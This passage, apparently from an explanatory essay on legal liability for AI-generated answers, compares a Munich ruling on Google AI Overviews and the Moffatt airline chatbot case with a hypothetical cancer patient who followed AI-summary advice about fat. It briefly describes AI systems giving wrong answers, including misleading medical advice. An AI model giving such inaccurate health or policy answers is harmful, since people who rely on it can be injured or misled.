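The patient with pancreatic cancer would have a harder case than any of the claimants who won. The Munich ruling protected companies described in an Overview, not readers who believed the Overview. Moffatt believed a wrong answer and got compensation, but from an airline that had sold the tickets and misstated its own terms. A patient who had followed the advice about fat would probably have to persuade a court that Google owes a duty of care to readers of a free summary. The patient would also have to prove that the advice, not the disease, caused the harm.
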